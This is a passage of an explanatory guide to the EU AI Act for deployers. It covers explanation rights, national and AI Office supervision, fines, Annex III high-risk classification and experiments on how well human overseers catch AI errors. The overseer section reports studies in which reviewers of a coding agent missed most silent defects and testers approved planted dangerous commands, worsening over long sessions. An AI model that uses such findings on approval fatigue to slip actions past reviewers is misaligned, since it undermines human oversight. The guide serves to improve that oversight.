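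The deployer must send the results to the market surveillance authority, using the AI Office's template. The deployer may rely on earlier assessments in similar cases, including the provider's, but must update the information when it changes. Since the amendment, it can refer to the relevant parts of its data protection impact assessment instead of repeating them.

### The right to an explanation

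Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that a deployer makes on the basis of an Annex III system's output, except in critical infrastructure. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then explain the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

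The right also applies when a person made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. A rejected applicant could ask the retailer how the agent's score affected the outcome and what the recruiter did with it. The retailer can answer properly only if the recruiter recorded a reason. Article 86 does not entitle the applicant to a new decision, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

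It is unclear when this right takes effect. Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in a different chapter. But the right depends on a system being high-risk, and the classification rules in Article 6 do not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. People probably cannot rely on Article 86 before then, but an applicant could argue that it already applies because Annex III lists recruitment. Employers would therefore be wise to have explanations ready.

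### Who supervises deployers

National market surveillance authorities will supervise most deployers. Member states had to designate them by 2 August 2025, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*, and the Commission can open infringement proceedings against states that did not.

Many member states were late in naming a single point of contact, the office that connects national authorities with the AI Office and with each other (Bundesnetzagentur, *Single Point of Contact*). In March 2026, the European Parliament's research service counted only eight of the 27 countries on the Commission's list of these offices, according to Shadow AI Watch's *EU AI Act enforcement member states behind schedule 2026* (2026).

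EU countries were still at different stages of setting up supervision in the second half of the year. Germany's implementing law took effect on 29 July and put the Federal Network Agency in charge of market surveillance and complaints, as Telecompaper's *Federal Network Agency takes central role in AI Regulation monitoring* reports. Denmark had not yet designated a national supervisor on 6 August, according to *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026), an article in the Danish newspaper B.T.

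Designating authorities will not by itself make enforcement consistent. *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, warns that such a decentralised system may lead to fragmentation. Schrepel (2026) mapped national AI laws and bills in *One AI Act, twenty-seven administrations* and concluded that differences in enforcement now test the single market more than differences in national rules do. A retailer with shops in several countries should find out which authority covers recruitment in each.

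Under the amended Article 75, the Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence to supervise AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, or belongs to the same undertaking as the model's developer. The exceptions include AI in regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as certain systems from financial institutions and law enforcement authorities. The AI Office is also responsible for AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine.

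The AI Office's competence extends to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same undertaking. Under Recital 31, national authorities supervise other deployers. If the retailer buys an agent that an AI laboratory built on its own model, the AI Office supervises the laboratory and a national authority supervises the retailer. If the retailer builds its own agent on a rented model, the national authority normally supervises it as both provider and deployer. ChatGPT is now a designated very large online search engine (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*), but an unrelated company that uses it remains under national supervision.

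This division could delay cases when the cause of a problem is unclear. If recruiters cannot stop the laboratory's agent, the fault may lie in its design or in the retailer's settings. The national authority can ask the AI Office to examine the laboratory's part, but the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act. The AI Office also has limited resources. Uuk cites a *New York Times* report that its AI safety unit has only about 40 people.

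### Fines

A deployer that breaches Article 26 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The limit is the higher of these figures for large companies, and the lower for small and medium-sized enterprises and the somewhat larger "small mid-caps". A retailer with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €60 million, and a small company with a turnover of €20 million up to €600,000.

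Authorities must consider the circumstances when they set a fine, including how many people the breach affected, whether it was negligent and whether the company reported it. They must also consider the technical and organisational measures the company had taken, so records of overseers' training and decisions could reduce the amount. Each member state decides how far its public bodies can be fined. The European Data Protection Supervisor can fine EU institutions up to €750,000 for breaches other than banned practices.

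Article 99(4) lists the provisions to which the €15 million or 3% limit applies. It includes only one of the four main provisions for deployers:

| Provision | Who must comply | Start date | Listed in Article 99(4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4: AI literacy | All providers and deployers | 2 February 2025; softer version since 27 July 2026 | No |
| Article 26: deployer duties | Deployers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III); 2 August 2028 (Annex I) | Yes |
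| Article 27: impact assessment | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain credit and insurance deployers | 2 December 2027 | No |
| Article 86: explanations | Deployers that base significant decisions on Annex III systems, except in critical infrastructure | Formally 2 August 2026; probably 2 December 2027 in practice | No |

Member states can still penalise breaches of the other three, because Article 99(1) requires them to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. These may be fines, warnings or other measures, so a bank that skips its impact assessment could face a fine in one country and a warning in another. Under the new Article 75c, the AI Office can fine the companies it supervises up to the Article 99(4) limit for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99(4) does not list.

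## How well human overseers catch errors

Article 14 requires effective oversight, and several recent experiments have measured how well people provide it. Recruiters, teachers and programmers who checked a machine's work corrected some of its errors but missed many, and in some experiments they missed more than half. How well they did depended on the kind of error, the effort of correcting it and their knowledge of the subject. Most of the experiments used simulated decisions, so their percentages do not transfer directly to a retailer's recruitment agent.

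### Checking an AI system's advice

The experiment closest to the Act's concerns comes from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's research service. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants had earlier solved sums or played a lending game, and the professionals' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

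One group decided alone. A second group saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw grades from a system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. They favoured women without AI, showed no gender preference with the fair system, and favoured men with the discriminatory one. The discriminatory system also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not reduce bias by nationality. Having a human decision-maker who knew about the bias therefore did not stop it from affecting the outcome.

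Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias, and found that people overrode the systems partly to suit their own preferences. An employer that monitors only the AI system's scores would miss any discrimination that its recruiters add.

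The pay scheme rewarded professionals for picking strong performers, and nobody asked them to prevent discrimination, so overseers explicitly given that task might do better. However, in follow-up interviews, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

The direction of an error can also affect how well people catch it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work already graded 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the grade and others that an AI system had. The grade was too low in one version, where the fair grade was 8, and too high in another, where it was 2. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair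 grade themselves.

When the grade of 5 was too harsh and teachers were told it came from a colleague, their own grades were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one. The gap was 22% larger when they were told it came from an AI system. When the 5 was too generous, the stated source made no statistically significant difference. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence.

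In recruitment, an overly harsh score can get a good applicant rejected. If recruiters react as the teachers did, they will be slowest to correct the errors that harm applicants most. However, the study tested only grading, and each teacher reviewed a single case with the right answers visible. Real reviewers also face ambiguity, time pressure and fatigue, which could make them more or less deferential.

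People also correct fewer errors when correcting them takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 US online workers check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to correct the errors they flagged accepted more wrong figures than those who only had to flag errors. The recruiter who must write a justification and call the shop manager for every rejection they overturn has a similar reason to let mistakes stand.

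Participants' attitudes to AI predicted their performance better than demographic factors did. Those who had expressed scepticism in an earlier survey found more errors, while performance bonuses had no consistent effect. Employers should therefore be careful about appointing their keenest AI users as overseers, and should not expect bonuses to make up for a cumbersome correction process.

### Supervising agents

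An agent's work is harder to check than a single score because the error may be in any one of many steps. Organisations still depend heavily on people to check agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems, 74% of which relied primarily on human evaluation.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026) tested how well 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Each participant completed six short programming tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it failed the automatic checks, and in two it contained a defect that the checks missed. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

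Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An overseer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that they have found the errors.

Time spent on a task was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though part of the difference may be the time the repair took. Programming skill also helped. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects, and the six beginners resolved 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

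A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

A much larger test, reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), found a lower detection rate. The 1,053 paid professional testers used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, in a test environment. The agent asked for permission before it acted, and in each session the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

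Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most permission requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working on projects that weren't their own and had little to lose from a bad command. People may be more careful with their own company's data. Even so, the decline over a session should concern any employer that plans to have one recruiter approve hundreds of actions in a row.

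### What approval rates show

In everyday use, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93% and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A high approval rate does not prove inattention. If 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would refuse those 30 and approve 97%. A careless reviewer who refused 30 harmless requests at random would also approve 97%, while letting every harmful one through. To tell the two reviewers apart, someone has to know which requests were harmful.

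The rate also leaves out requests that users never see. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. An employer that counts only recorded approvals could overlook people who have turned approvals off.

Claude Code users refuse 3% of its permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting work. This suggests that they engage more with a plan than with a single command, although they may also reject plans because they have changed their minds about what they want.

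Experience changes how people supervise agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that the share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent) compared with about 5% for new users.

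Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the agent and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but the interruption rate does not measure how many errors people catch. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), and in another 17% of cases because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who persist for 750 sessions may also differ from those who give up early.

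Anthropic concludes that lawmakers should not require people to approve every action. Article 14 contains no such general rule, so the Act already leaves room for the monitoring that experienced users seem to prefer. But Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to test. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works, whereas a recruiter cannot quickly find out whether a rejected applicant would have been good at the job.

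### The critique of oversight requirements

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, and medical experiments later found it among doctors. In one experiment, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

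Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and used such findings to criticize them. Green concluded that people cannot reliably perform the oversight the policies expect, and that the policies therefore make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the algorithms cause.

Later experiments largely support the first premise but complicate the explanation. The recruiters and bankers in the Joint Research Centre's experiment ignored much of the advice and still failed to prevent discrimination. The Greek teachers deferred more to AI than to a colleague only when the grade was too harsh. Overseers make several kinds of mistake, so training them only to distrust the system could lead them to overturn more of its correct results.

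Oversight still has some use. The programmers who resolved 39% of silent defects prevented errors that would otherwise have gone through. Whether this is enough depends on how serious the remaining errors are and how many new ones the reviewers introduce.

The second premise has less direct evidence, because these experiments measured how individuals decide and did not test whether a legal requirement leads organisations to adopt worse systems. The Act also partly answers the objection by requiring providers to reduce risks through design before they rely on overseers. An employer could still blame the recruiter who clicked "approve" and neglect the faulty agent.

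Green proposes institutional oversight instead. A government agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show empirical evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve that justification democratically. The Act has no general requirement for such approval, but an organisation can choose to test its overseers before relying on them, as Green's first step would require.

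### Better interfaces, training and testing

The most obvious reply to Green is that better tools would make people better overseers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in three studies of an agent that uses a web browser, each with 12 participants. In the first, participants found the usual log of the agent's steps long and tiring to check. In one task, participants worked with the agent to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 attempts produced a wrong answer.

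The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it, but their overall accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. With only 12 participants, the study could have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy. Vendors still have reason to test whether a new dashboard helps people find errors, because users may like it and work faster without becoming more accurate.

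*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. In the browser studies, participants often accepted an agent's wrong answer because the process behind it looked reasonable.

Making errors visible may work better than explaining outputs. The programmers readily noticed faulty code when a check failed. For the recruitment agent, a vendor could likewise add an automatic test that flags any rejected applicant who meets all the listed requirements. The recruiter would then have a specific conflict to resolve, but such tests catch only the kinds of error someone has anticipated.

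Some evidence also supports training. *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, an experiment with biased AI advice, found that 93% of warned participants reported noticing errors, compared with 81.6% of unwarned participants. The warning also led people to adopt less of the AI system's bias. However, it is easier to report noticing errors than to correct them, and the Joint Research Centre's participants followed a discriminatory system despite being told about it.

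Subject knowledge appears to help more consistently. Skilled programmers and experienced radiologists did better than beginners but still missed many errors. Deployers must appoint competent overseers, and these findings favour people who could do the task without the AI system. The deployer also needs to keep them in practice, since overseers who never assess an application themselves may lose the skill they need to correct the agent.

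An organisation can test whatever measures it chooses by planting known errors. This is difficult in recruitment because people may disagree about what counts as an error. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that an overseer who protects applicants' rights has to consider EU non-discrimination law, which depends on context and has no single statistical measure of fairness. It is therefore hard to show that automation bias caused a particular decision when the right decision is disputed.

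The retailer can partly avoid this by planting errors that nobody would dispute, such as a rejection for lacking a certificate that the applicant plainly has. For harder cases, two experienced recruiters could assess a sample without seeing the agent's score. Frequent disagreement between them would show that the retailer's criteria are too vague for anyone to oversee the agent consistently, although agreement would not prove that they were right.

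### Fewer but better chosen checks

Reviewing every decision can do more harm than good when most decisions are already correct. In an invented example, an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers check them all, catching 40% of the errors (8 decisions) but wrongly overturning 1% of the correct decisions (about 10).

The agent makes 1,000 decisions in a day, of which 20 are wrong. The reviewers correct eight of these and leave the other 12 in place. They also overturn about ten of the 980 correct decisions, so the day ends with about 22 wrong decisions, two more than without review. If confirming a decision takes two minutes and overturning one takes 15, the day's reviews take about 37 hours and require five full-time reviewers.

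Now suppose the retailer selects 200 decisions for closer review, such as those near the threshold or with unusual qualifications, and these contain 12 of the 20 errors. With five minutes for each confirmed decision, the reviewers catch 70% of these errors and still wrongly overturn 1% of the correct decisions. All the figures in the table are invented daily averages.

| | No review | Review of all 1,000 | Review of 200 selected |
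|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught | 0 | 8 | 8.4 |
| Errors left | 20 | 12 | 11.6 |
| New errors made | 0 | 9.8 | 1.9 |
| Wrong decisions at the end of the day | 20 | 21.8 | 13.5 |
| Review time | 0 | 37 hours | 18 hours |

In the full review, the team would have to catch at least 49% of the agent's errors to offset the ones it introduces. Review becomes less useful as the agent improves. If only 1% of the agent's decisions were wrong, the reviewers would correct four and wrongly change about ten correct ones. If 10% were wrong, they would correct 40 and wrongly change nine, so the review would be well worth doing.

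The totals count all errors equally, though some may matter more than others. If reviewers can only overturn rejections, each error they introduce leads to an unnecessary interview, while each error they correct gives a good applicant a fair chance. The retailer might reasonably accept ten unnecessary interviews to avoid wrongly rejecting eight good applicants.

Selective review also depends on choosing the right cases. In the example, eight of the 20 errors fall outside the selection, so nobody would find them. The retailer should therefore also review a small random sample of the remaining decisions, and overseers must still be able to open and reverse any decision.

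Some systems make this selection easier than others. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a test of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's. A buyer who compares only accuracy would miss a large difference in staff costs.

Many users of agents apparently want fewer interruptions, even though they don't believe that existing checks catch every error. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, in which 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two preferred them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Of the 21 users, 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

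Overseers can also make checks before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers and found four forms of oversight: setting limits in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it live and reviewing its work afterwards. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) proposes that interfaces show how the agent's behaviour relates to the user's instructions, so that people oversee changes to what they delegated instead of approving each action. For the recruitment agent, a recruiter might approve the criteria for each vacancy and receive an alert if the agent starts to apply a different criterion.

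This approach is consistent with the high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code, but neither that rate nor the interviews show that people catch more errors this way. As with any other arrangement, the retailer would have to test it by planting errors.

### Records that show whether overseers are effective

An organisation needs its own figures, because the published ones vary so much with the task. Ordinary business results will not be enough. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight, includes a hiring example whose listed outcomes are time-to-hire and the later job performance of the people hired. Neither would reveal a good applicant whom the agent rejected. The retailer could record:

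- the share of planted errors that overseers catch, separately for unfair rejections and undeserved passes;
- the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn, based on a second review by someone who has not seen the agent's score;
- the time they spend on each case, and how their detection rate changes over a shift;
- the time between an error and the overseer's intervention, and the number of actions the agent takes in between;
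- the pattern of overrides by recruiter and, where data protection law allows, by applicants' gender and nationality;
- the number of overrides that managers later reverse, and their reasons.

The planted cases must look real to the recruiter but must not trigger real emails or take an interview slot from a real applicant. The retailer also needs enough of them to estimate the detection rate precisely. If recruiters catch 8 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 64%. If they catch 80 of 200, the range narrows to about 33% to 47%. A small employer could collect results over several months or share tests with its vendor's other customers.

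Overseers should see how well they catch errors. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their performance and possible biases, along with guidance on when to override the AI. In the coding study, participants resolved 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Practice may explain some of the improvement.

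The retailer should decide in advance how it will respond to poor results. It could set a minimum detection rate for each type of error and, if recruiters fall below it, shorten their shifts, simplify corrections or take the decision away from the agent. Without a minimum, it could keep recording that its recruiters miss most unfair rejections without changing anything.

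## Which uses count as high-risk

The oversight duties in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act apply only to high-risk systems, so an organisation has to classify a system before it can tell whether it must assign people to oversee it. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk either through regulated products (Annex I) or through listed uses (Annex III).

The European Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, provide the most detailed help. The Commission expected to finish them by the end of the year, but as of 6 December it does not appear to have adopted a final version, so the draft's examples may still change. The draft also predates the July amendment and does not reflect everything in it.

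### AI in regulated products

An AI system is high-risk through the product route if it is a product covered by one of the laws in Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. The laws in Annex I cover toys, lifts, radio equipment, medical devices, cars and aircraft, among other things.

Under the Act's original definition, a component counted as a safety component if its provider intended it to prevent or reduce danger, or if its failure could endanger people or property. The European Commission gives the example of AI that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Although saving energy is not a safety function, the system would be a safety component if its failure could cause a fire or a carbon monoxide leak. AI that only adjusts the heating to a family's habits would not be one, since its failure would mean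 a cold house or a higher bill.

The 2026 amendment narrowed the definition in Article 3(14), but the draft quotes the old wording. Manufacturers should therefore check the draft's borderline examples, including the gas appliance, against the amended definition.

Some product laws let a manufacturer assess its own product if it follows harmonised standards. The Commission's view is that using this option does not change whether the AI in the product is high-risk, and recital 15 of the new Toys Safety Regulation supports that reading for toys. On the Commission's view, a toy maker that assesses its own toy would be wrong to argue that the AI in it is not high-risk because the toy does not "require" an outside assessment. The AI could therefore be high-risk even if no outside body ever checks it.

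In the draft, a factory robot that stops when it detects a person is still an example of a safety component under the Act, although the amendment has since moved machinery to its own regulation. The Act already had a similar arrangement for cars, trains and aircraft, leaving most of their AI requirements to the laws for those sectors.

An agent that reads email or ranks job applicants will rarely be part of a regulated product, so Annex III matters more for most organisations that use agents.

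### Intended purpose

Under Annex III, whether a system is high-risk depends on its intended purpose. The provider has to classify the system before selling it or putting it into service, even if no one later uses it for that purpose.

Classifying a product sold as CV screening software is easy, but classifying a general office assistant that can draft emails, summarise contracts and rank job applicants is harder. Under paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft, such a system is high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. The Commission will regard those uses as part of the intended purpose, particularly where they are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable".

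Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough to avoid this. If the vendor's terms forbid recruitment but its website shows a manager using the assistant to shortlist applicants, the Commission would still treat recruitment as an intended use. The vendor has to describe the limits clearly and consistently in its terms, manuals and advertising. Technical limits can help too. In its chapter on elections, the Commission accepts that a general chatbot is not high-risk if it has sufficient safeguards, such as refusing to give voting advice.

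Paragraph 12 also affects customers that find new uses for a product. If the vendor never excluded recruitment, a retailer that uses the assistant to rank job applicants probably remains a deployer rather than becoming the provider. The retailer should therefore keep copies of the vendor's terms and sales pages from the time of purchase, because the vendor may change them later.

Vendors have grounds to object to paragraph 12. The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider specifies and treats foreseeable misuse separately, but paragraph 12 comes close to treating a use the provider doesn't mention as one it specified. Read literally, it could make almost any general assistant high-risk in several areas. Vendors would then have to prove accuracy and effective oversight for uses they never designed for. Many would probably exclude every listed use instead, which would pass the provider's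 obligations to customers who ignore the exclusion.

Job applicants seem worse off without paragraph 12, because a vendor could then sell its assistant to recruitment departments and avoid all the high-risk duties by never mentioning recruitment. The Commission's position is easier to defend when the vendor's marketing invites the high-risk use than when the vendor has only called its product versatile.

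### The eight areas of Annex III

Annex III names specific high-risk uses within eight areas, and the list is exhaustive, so a system is not high-risk merely because someone uses it in a sensitive area. For each area, the table gives one example that is high-risk and one that is not, all from the European Commission's draft.

| Area | High-risk | Not a listed use |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Inferring customers' emotions from their voices in a call centre | Comparing a traveller's face with the photo in their passport |
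| Critical infrastructure | Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Forecasting demand for electricity |
| Education | Grading exams that count towards a final mark | Checking homework for plagiarism |
| Employment | Scoring applicants' answers to decide whom to interview | Helping applicants tailor their CVs |
| Essential services and benefits | Recommending whether to grant someone unemployment benefit | Working out which office should handle an application |
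| Law enforcement | Checking whether video evidence has been altered | Finding similar break-in methods in recent thefts |
| Migration and borders | Giving travellers a risk score for border guards | Answering visa applicants' common questions |
| Justice and elections | Recommending whether a court should admit a case | Transcribing court hearings |

Some areas have further conditions. AI in critical infrastructure is high-risk only if it is a safety component and a member state has identified the operator as critical under a separate directive. The law enforcement uses cover the police and those who act on their behalf. An accounting firm that is legally required to look for money laundering acts on its own behalf, so its system is not high-risk in that area.

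The Commission must review the list every year. It can add or remove uses by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if the change meets the conditions in Article 7. A system that is not high-risk today could therefore become high-risk later without any change to its design.

### Employment

Employment is the high-risk area that many organisations will encounter first, because nearly every employer recruits. Annex III covers both recruitment and the management of existing workers, and the European Commission interprets both broadly. A recruitment tool is high-risk if it appreciably influences the outcome, even when a recruiter makes the final choice. The draft's examples include tools that search professional networks for candidates and background checks that label applicants "low" or "high risk".

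Targeted job advertising can also count as high-risk. An example is an AI system that uses people's age and browsing habits to choose who sees a vacancy on social media, which affects who can apply. An advertisement placed on a nursing website because nurses read it is not targeted in this sense, since every visitor can see it. A campaign that presents the company as a good employer without advertising a particular vacancy is also outside the list.

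Tools that applicants control are not high-risk under this heading. If an applicant uses one AI system to improve a CV and the retailer uses another to rank it, only the retailer's system falls within Annex III.

Whether a system for managing existing staff is high-risk can depend on the data it uses. In one of the Commission's examples, a retail company's scheduler ranks workers by punctuality, declined shifts and customer ratings, then gives the most important shifts to the highest-ranked workers. This system is high-risk because it evaluates workers' behaviour and affects their pay. A scheduler that considers only when people are available and whether they hold a forklift permit is not high-risk. If the vendor offers a setting called "prioritise reliable staff", a shop manager could make the second scheduler high-risk by turning it on.

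Whether a system is high-risk can also depend on who sees its results. Software that compares a salesperson's results with the company average is not on the high-risk list if it shows the comparison only to that person. If it also reports to a manager, it probably monitors performance and is high-risk. Tools for booking desks or planning business trips normally don't compare workers' results or report them to managers.

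The employment area also covers self-employed people. The draft includes a tutoring platform whose system suspends and eventually closes the accounts of tutors with low scores. The Commission treats this as termination, even though the tutors have no employment contract. Ordinary management decisions, such as when someone takes lunch during a shift, are not significant enough to count.

### Credit, insurance and public benefits

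Annex III covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or give them a credit score. The European Commission interprets this to make a credit agency's scoring system high-risk, even though other companies use the scores to make the decisions. A system that assesses only companies is not covered, even when the owner personally backs the company's loan. A system that only monitors existing loans for the bank's internal risk management is not covered either.

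The Commission also limits the credit rules to essential services, such as housing, electricity, mortgages and ordinary loans. It leaves out travel loans, premium credit cards and credit for buying securities. Relying on this limit is risky for lenders because a court could reject it. Point 5(b) of Annex III mentions only one exception, for detecting financial fraud, and elsewhere in the draft the Commission describes that as the only exemption. The best support for the limit is the heading of point 5, which refers to "essential" services. Even if the limit holds, a lender that uses the same system for mortgages and travel loans cannot benefit from it.

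For insurance, the list includes only life and health policies, so AI that prices car or home insurance is not high-risk under this point, however much it affects customers. The Commission does include private long-term care insurance and personal pensions.

For insurance, Annex III names only "risk assessment and pricing", which covers deciding whom to insure and how much to charge. The Commission's guidelines leave out the handling of claims, and this wording gave the Commission little room to add it. Policyholders may find the omission odd, since an insurer can do more harm by wrongly refusing to pay for cancer treatment than by charging a slightly high premium.

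For public benefits, the list covers systems that authorities, or companies acting for them, use to evaluate eligibility or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim benefits and services, such as unemployment benefit, social housing and home care. A system that decides the order of a waiting list is also high-risk, because someone who qualifies for help may still receive it too late. Tax reductions are not covered, because the Commission does not regard them as benefits or services.

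The same function can fall on different sides of the line. Fraud detection is a good example:

- A bank's system for spotting forged income statements is outside the credit rules if detecting fraud is its main purpose.
- A public authority's system for flagging suspicious sickness benefit applications is high-risk, because a flag can delay or stop a payment.
- A life insurer's pricing system remains high-risk if it also detects fraud. Only a separate fraud detection system would be outside the class.

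An organisation that records a tool simply as "fraud detection" will not have enough information to classify it.

### Why a human reviewer does not change the class

Under paragraphs 70 and 71 of the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot exempt a system from the high-risk rules "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and a system that ranks applicants still serves recruitment even if a recruiter confirms every ranking.

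In most of its examples, the Commission treats a system as high-risk even when a person reviews or can override its output. These include a ranking tool that recruiters may override, a system that recommends course levels that teachers may reject, and a benefits system that flags applications, each of which a case handler investigates. The Act requires human oversight because a system is high-risk, so having an overseer cannot exempt the system.

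The Joint Research Centre's experiment supports this approach, since a discriminatory AI system still influenced the choices of the professionals overseeing it. If having a human reviewer were enough to exempt a system, applicants would lose the protection of testing, documentation and logging and be left with a check that often fails.

Human involvement can still help to show that a system performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or that it improves work a person has already finished. For example, the Commission would exempt a system that transcribes and summarises a benefits officer's interview with an applicant, because the officer was present and can correct the summary. An officer who had not attended the interview would depend on the summary much more.

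The Commission would also exempt a system that summarises medical reports for a healthcare benefits decision, provided the officer reviews the relevant information in the reports themselves. An officer with too many files may stop opening the reports, and whatever the summary omits will then have no effect on the decision. The provider cannot observe this when it classifies the system, but it can make the review a condition of use and link each statement in the summary to its source passage.

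### The four conditions of the filter

Article 6(3) exempts systems that serve a listed use but do not materially influence decisions, an exception often called the filter. To qualify, a system must meet at least one of four conditions. The European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers cannot exempt a system simply because they consider it harmless, and the filter does not apply to AI in regulated products.

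For each condition, the table shows a task that could meet it and a change that would stop the system from meeting it. The table follows the Commission's examples and reasoning.

| Condition | Task that could qualify | Change that would disqualify it |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Narrow procedural task | Finding interview times that suit applicants and recruiters | Ranking the applicants |
| (b) Improving the result of a completed human activity | Correcting the language of a manager's finished promotion report | Proposing a different rating |
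| (c) Detecting patterns in past decisions | Checking anonymised hiring decisions for inconsistencies | Evaluating the recruiters who made them |
| (d) Preparatory task | Transcribing and neutrally summarising asylum interviews | Commenting on the applicant's credibility |

Conditions (a) and (d) overlap, and translating a benefits application can meet both. A preparatory task (d) must come before the assessment, while a narrow procedural task (a) can also take place during it.

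Condition (b) requires that a person has already reached a result. The system may make that result clearer or point out mistakes, but it may not replace it with a materially different one. Condition (c) allows the system more influence, because it can show that a decision differs from similar ones and a person may then change the decision after a full review. The system must not propose the new outcome itself.

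Small differences in design can determine whether a system is high-risk. If a recruiter lists the tasks and qualifications for a job and an AI system turns them into a job description, the Commission would exempt the system under condition (a). If the system chooses the required qualifications itself, the Commission would classify it as high-risk, because those requirements influence who can get the job. The retailer could use the same writing assistant in both ways.

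One of the draft's examples is hard to reconcile with such a narrow reading. A human supervisor who suspects a student of cheating in an online test asks an AI system to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The system analyses the student's typing and mouse movements and reports whether they are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system under condition (b), on the ground that it improves a completed human activity.

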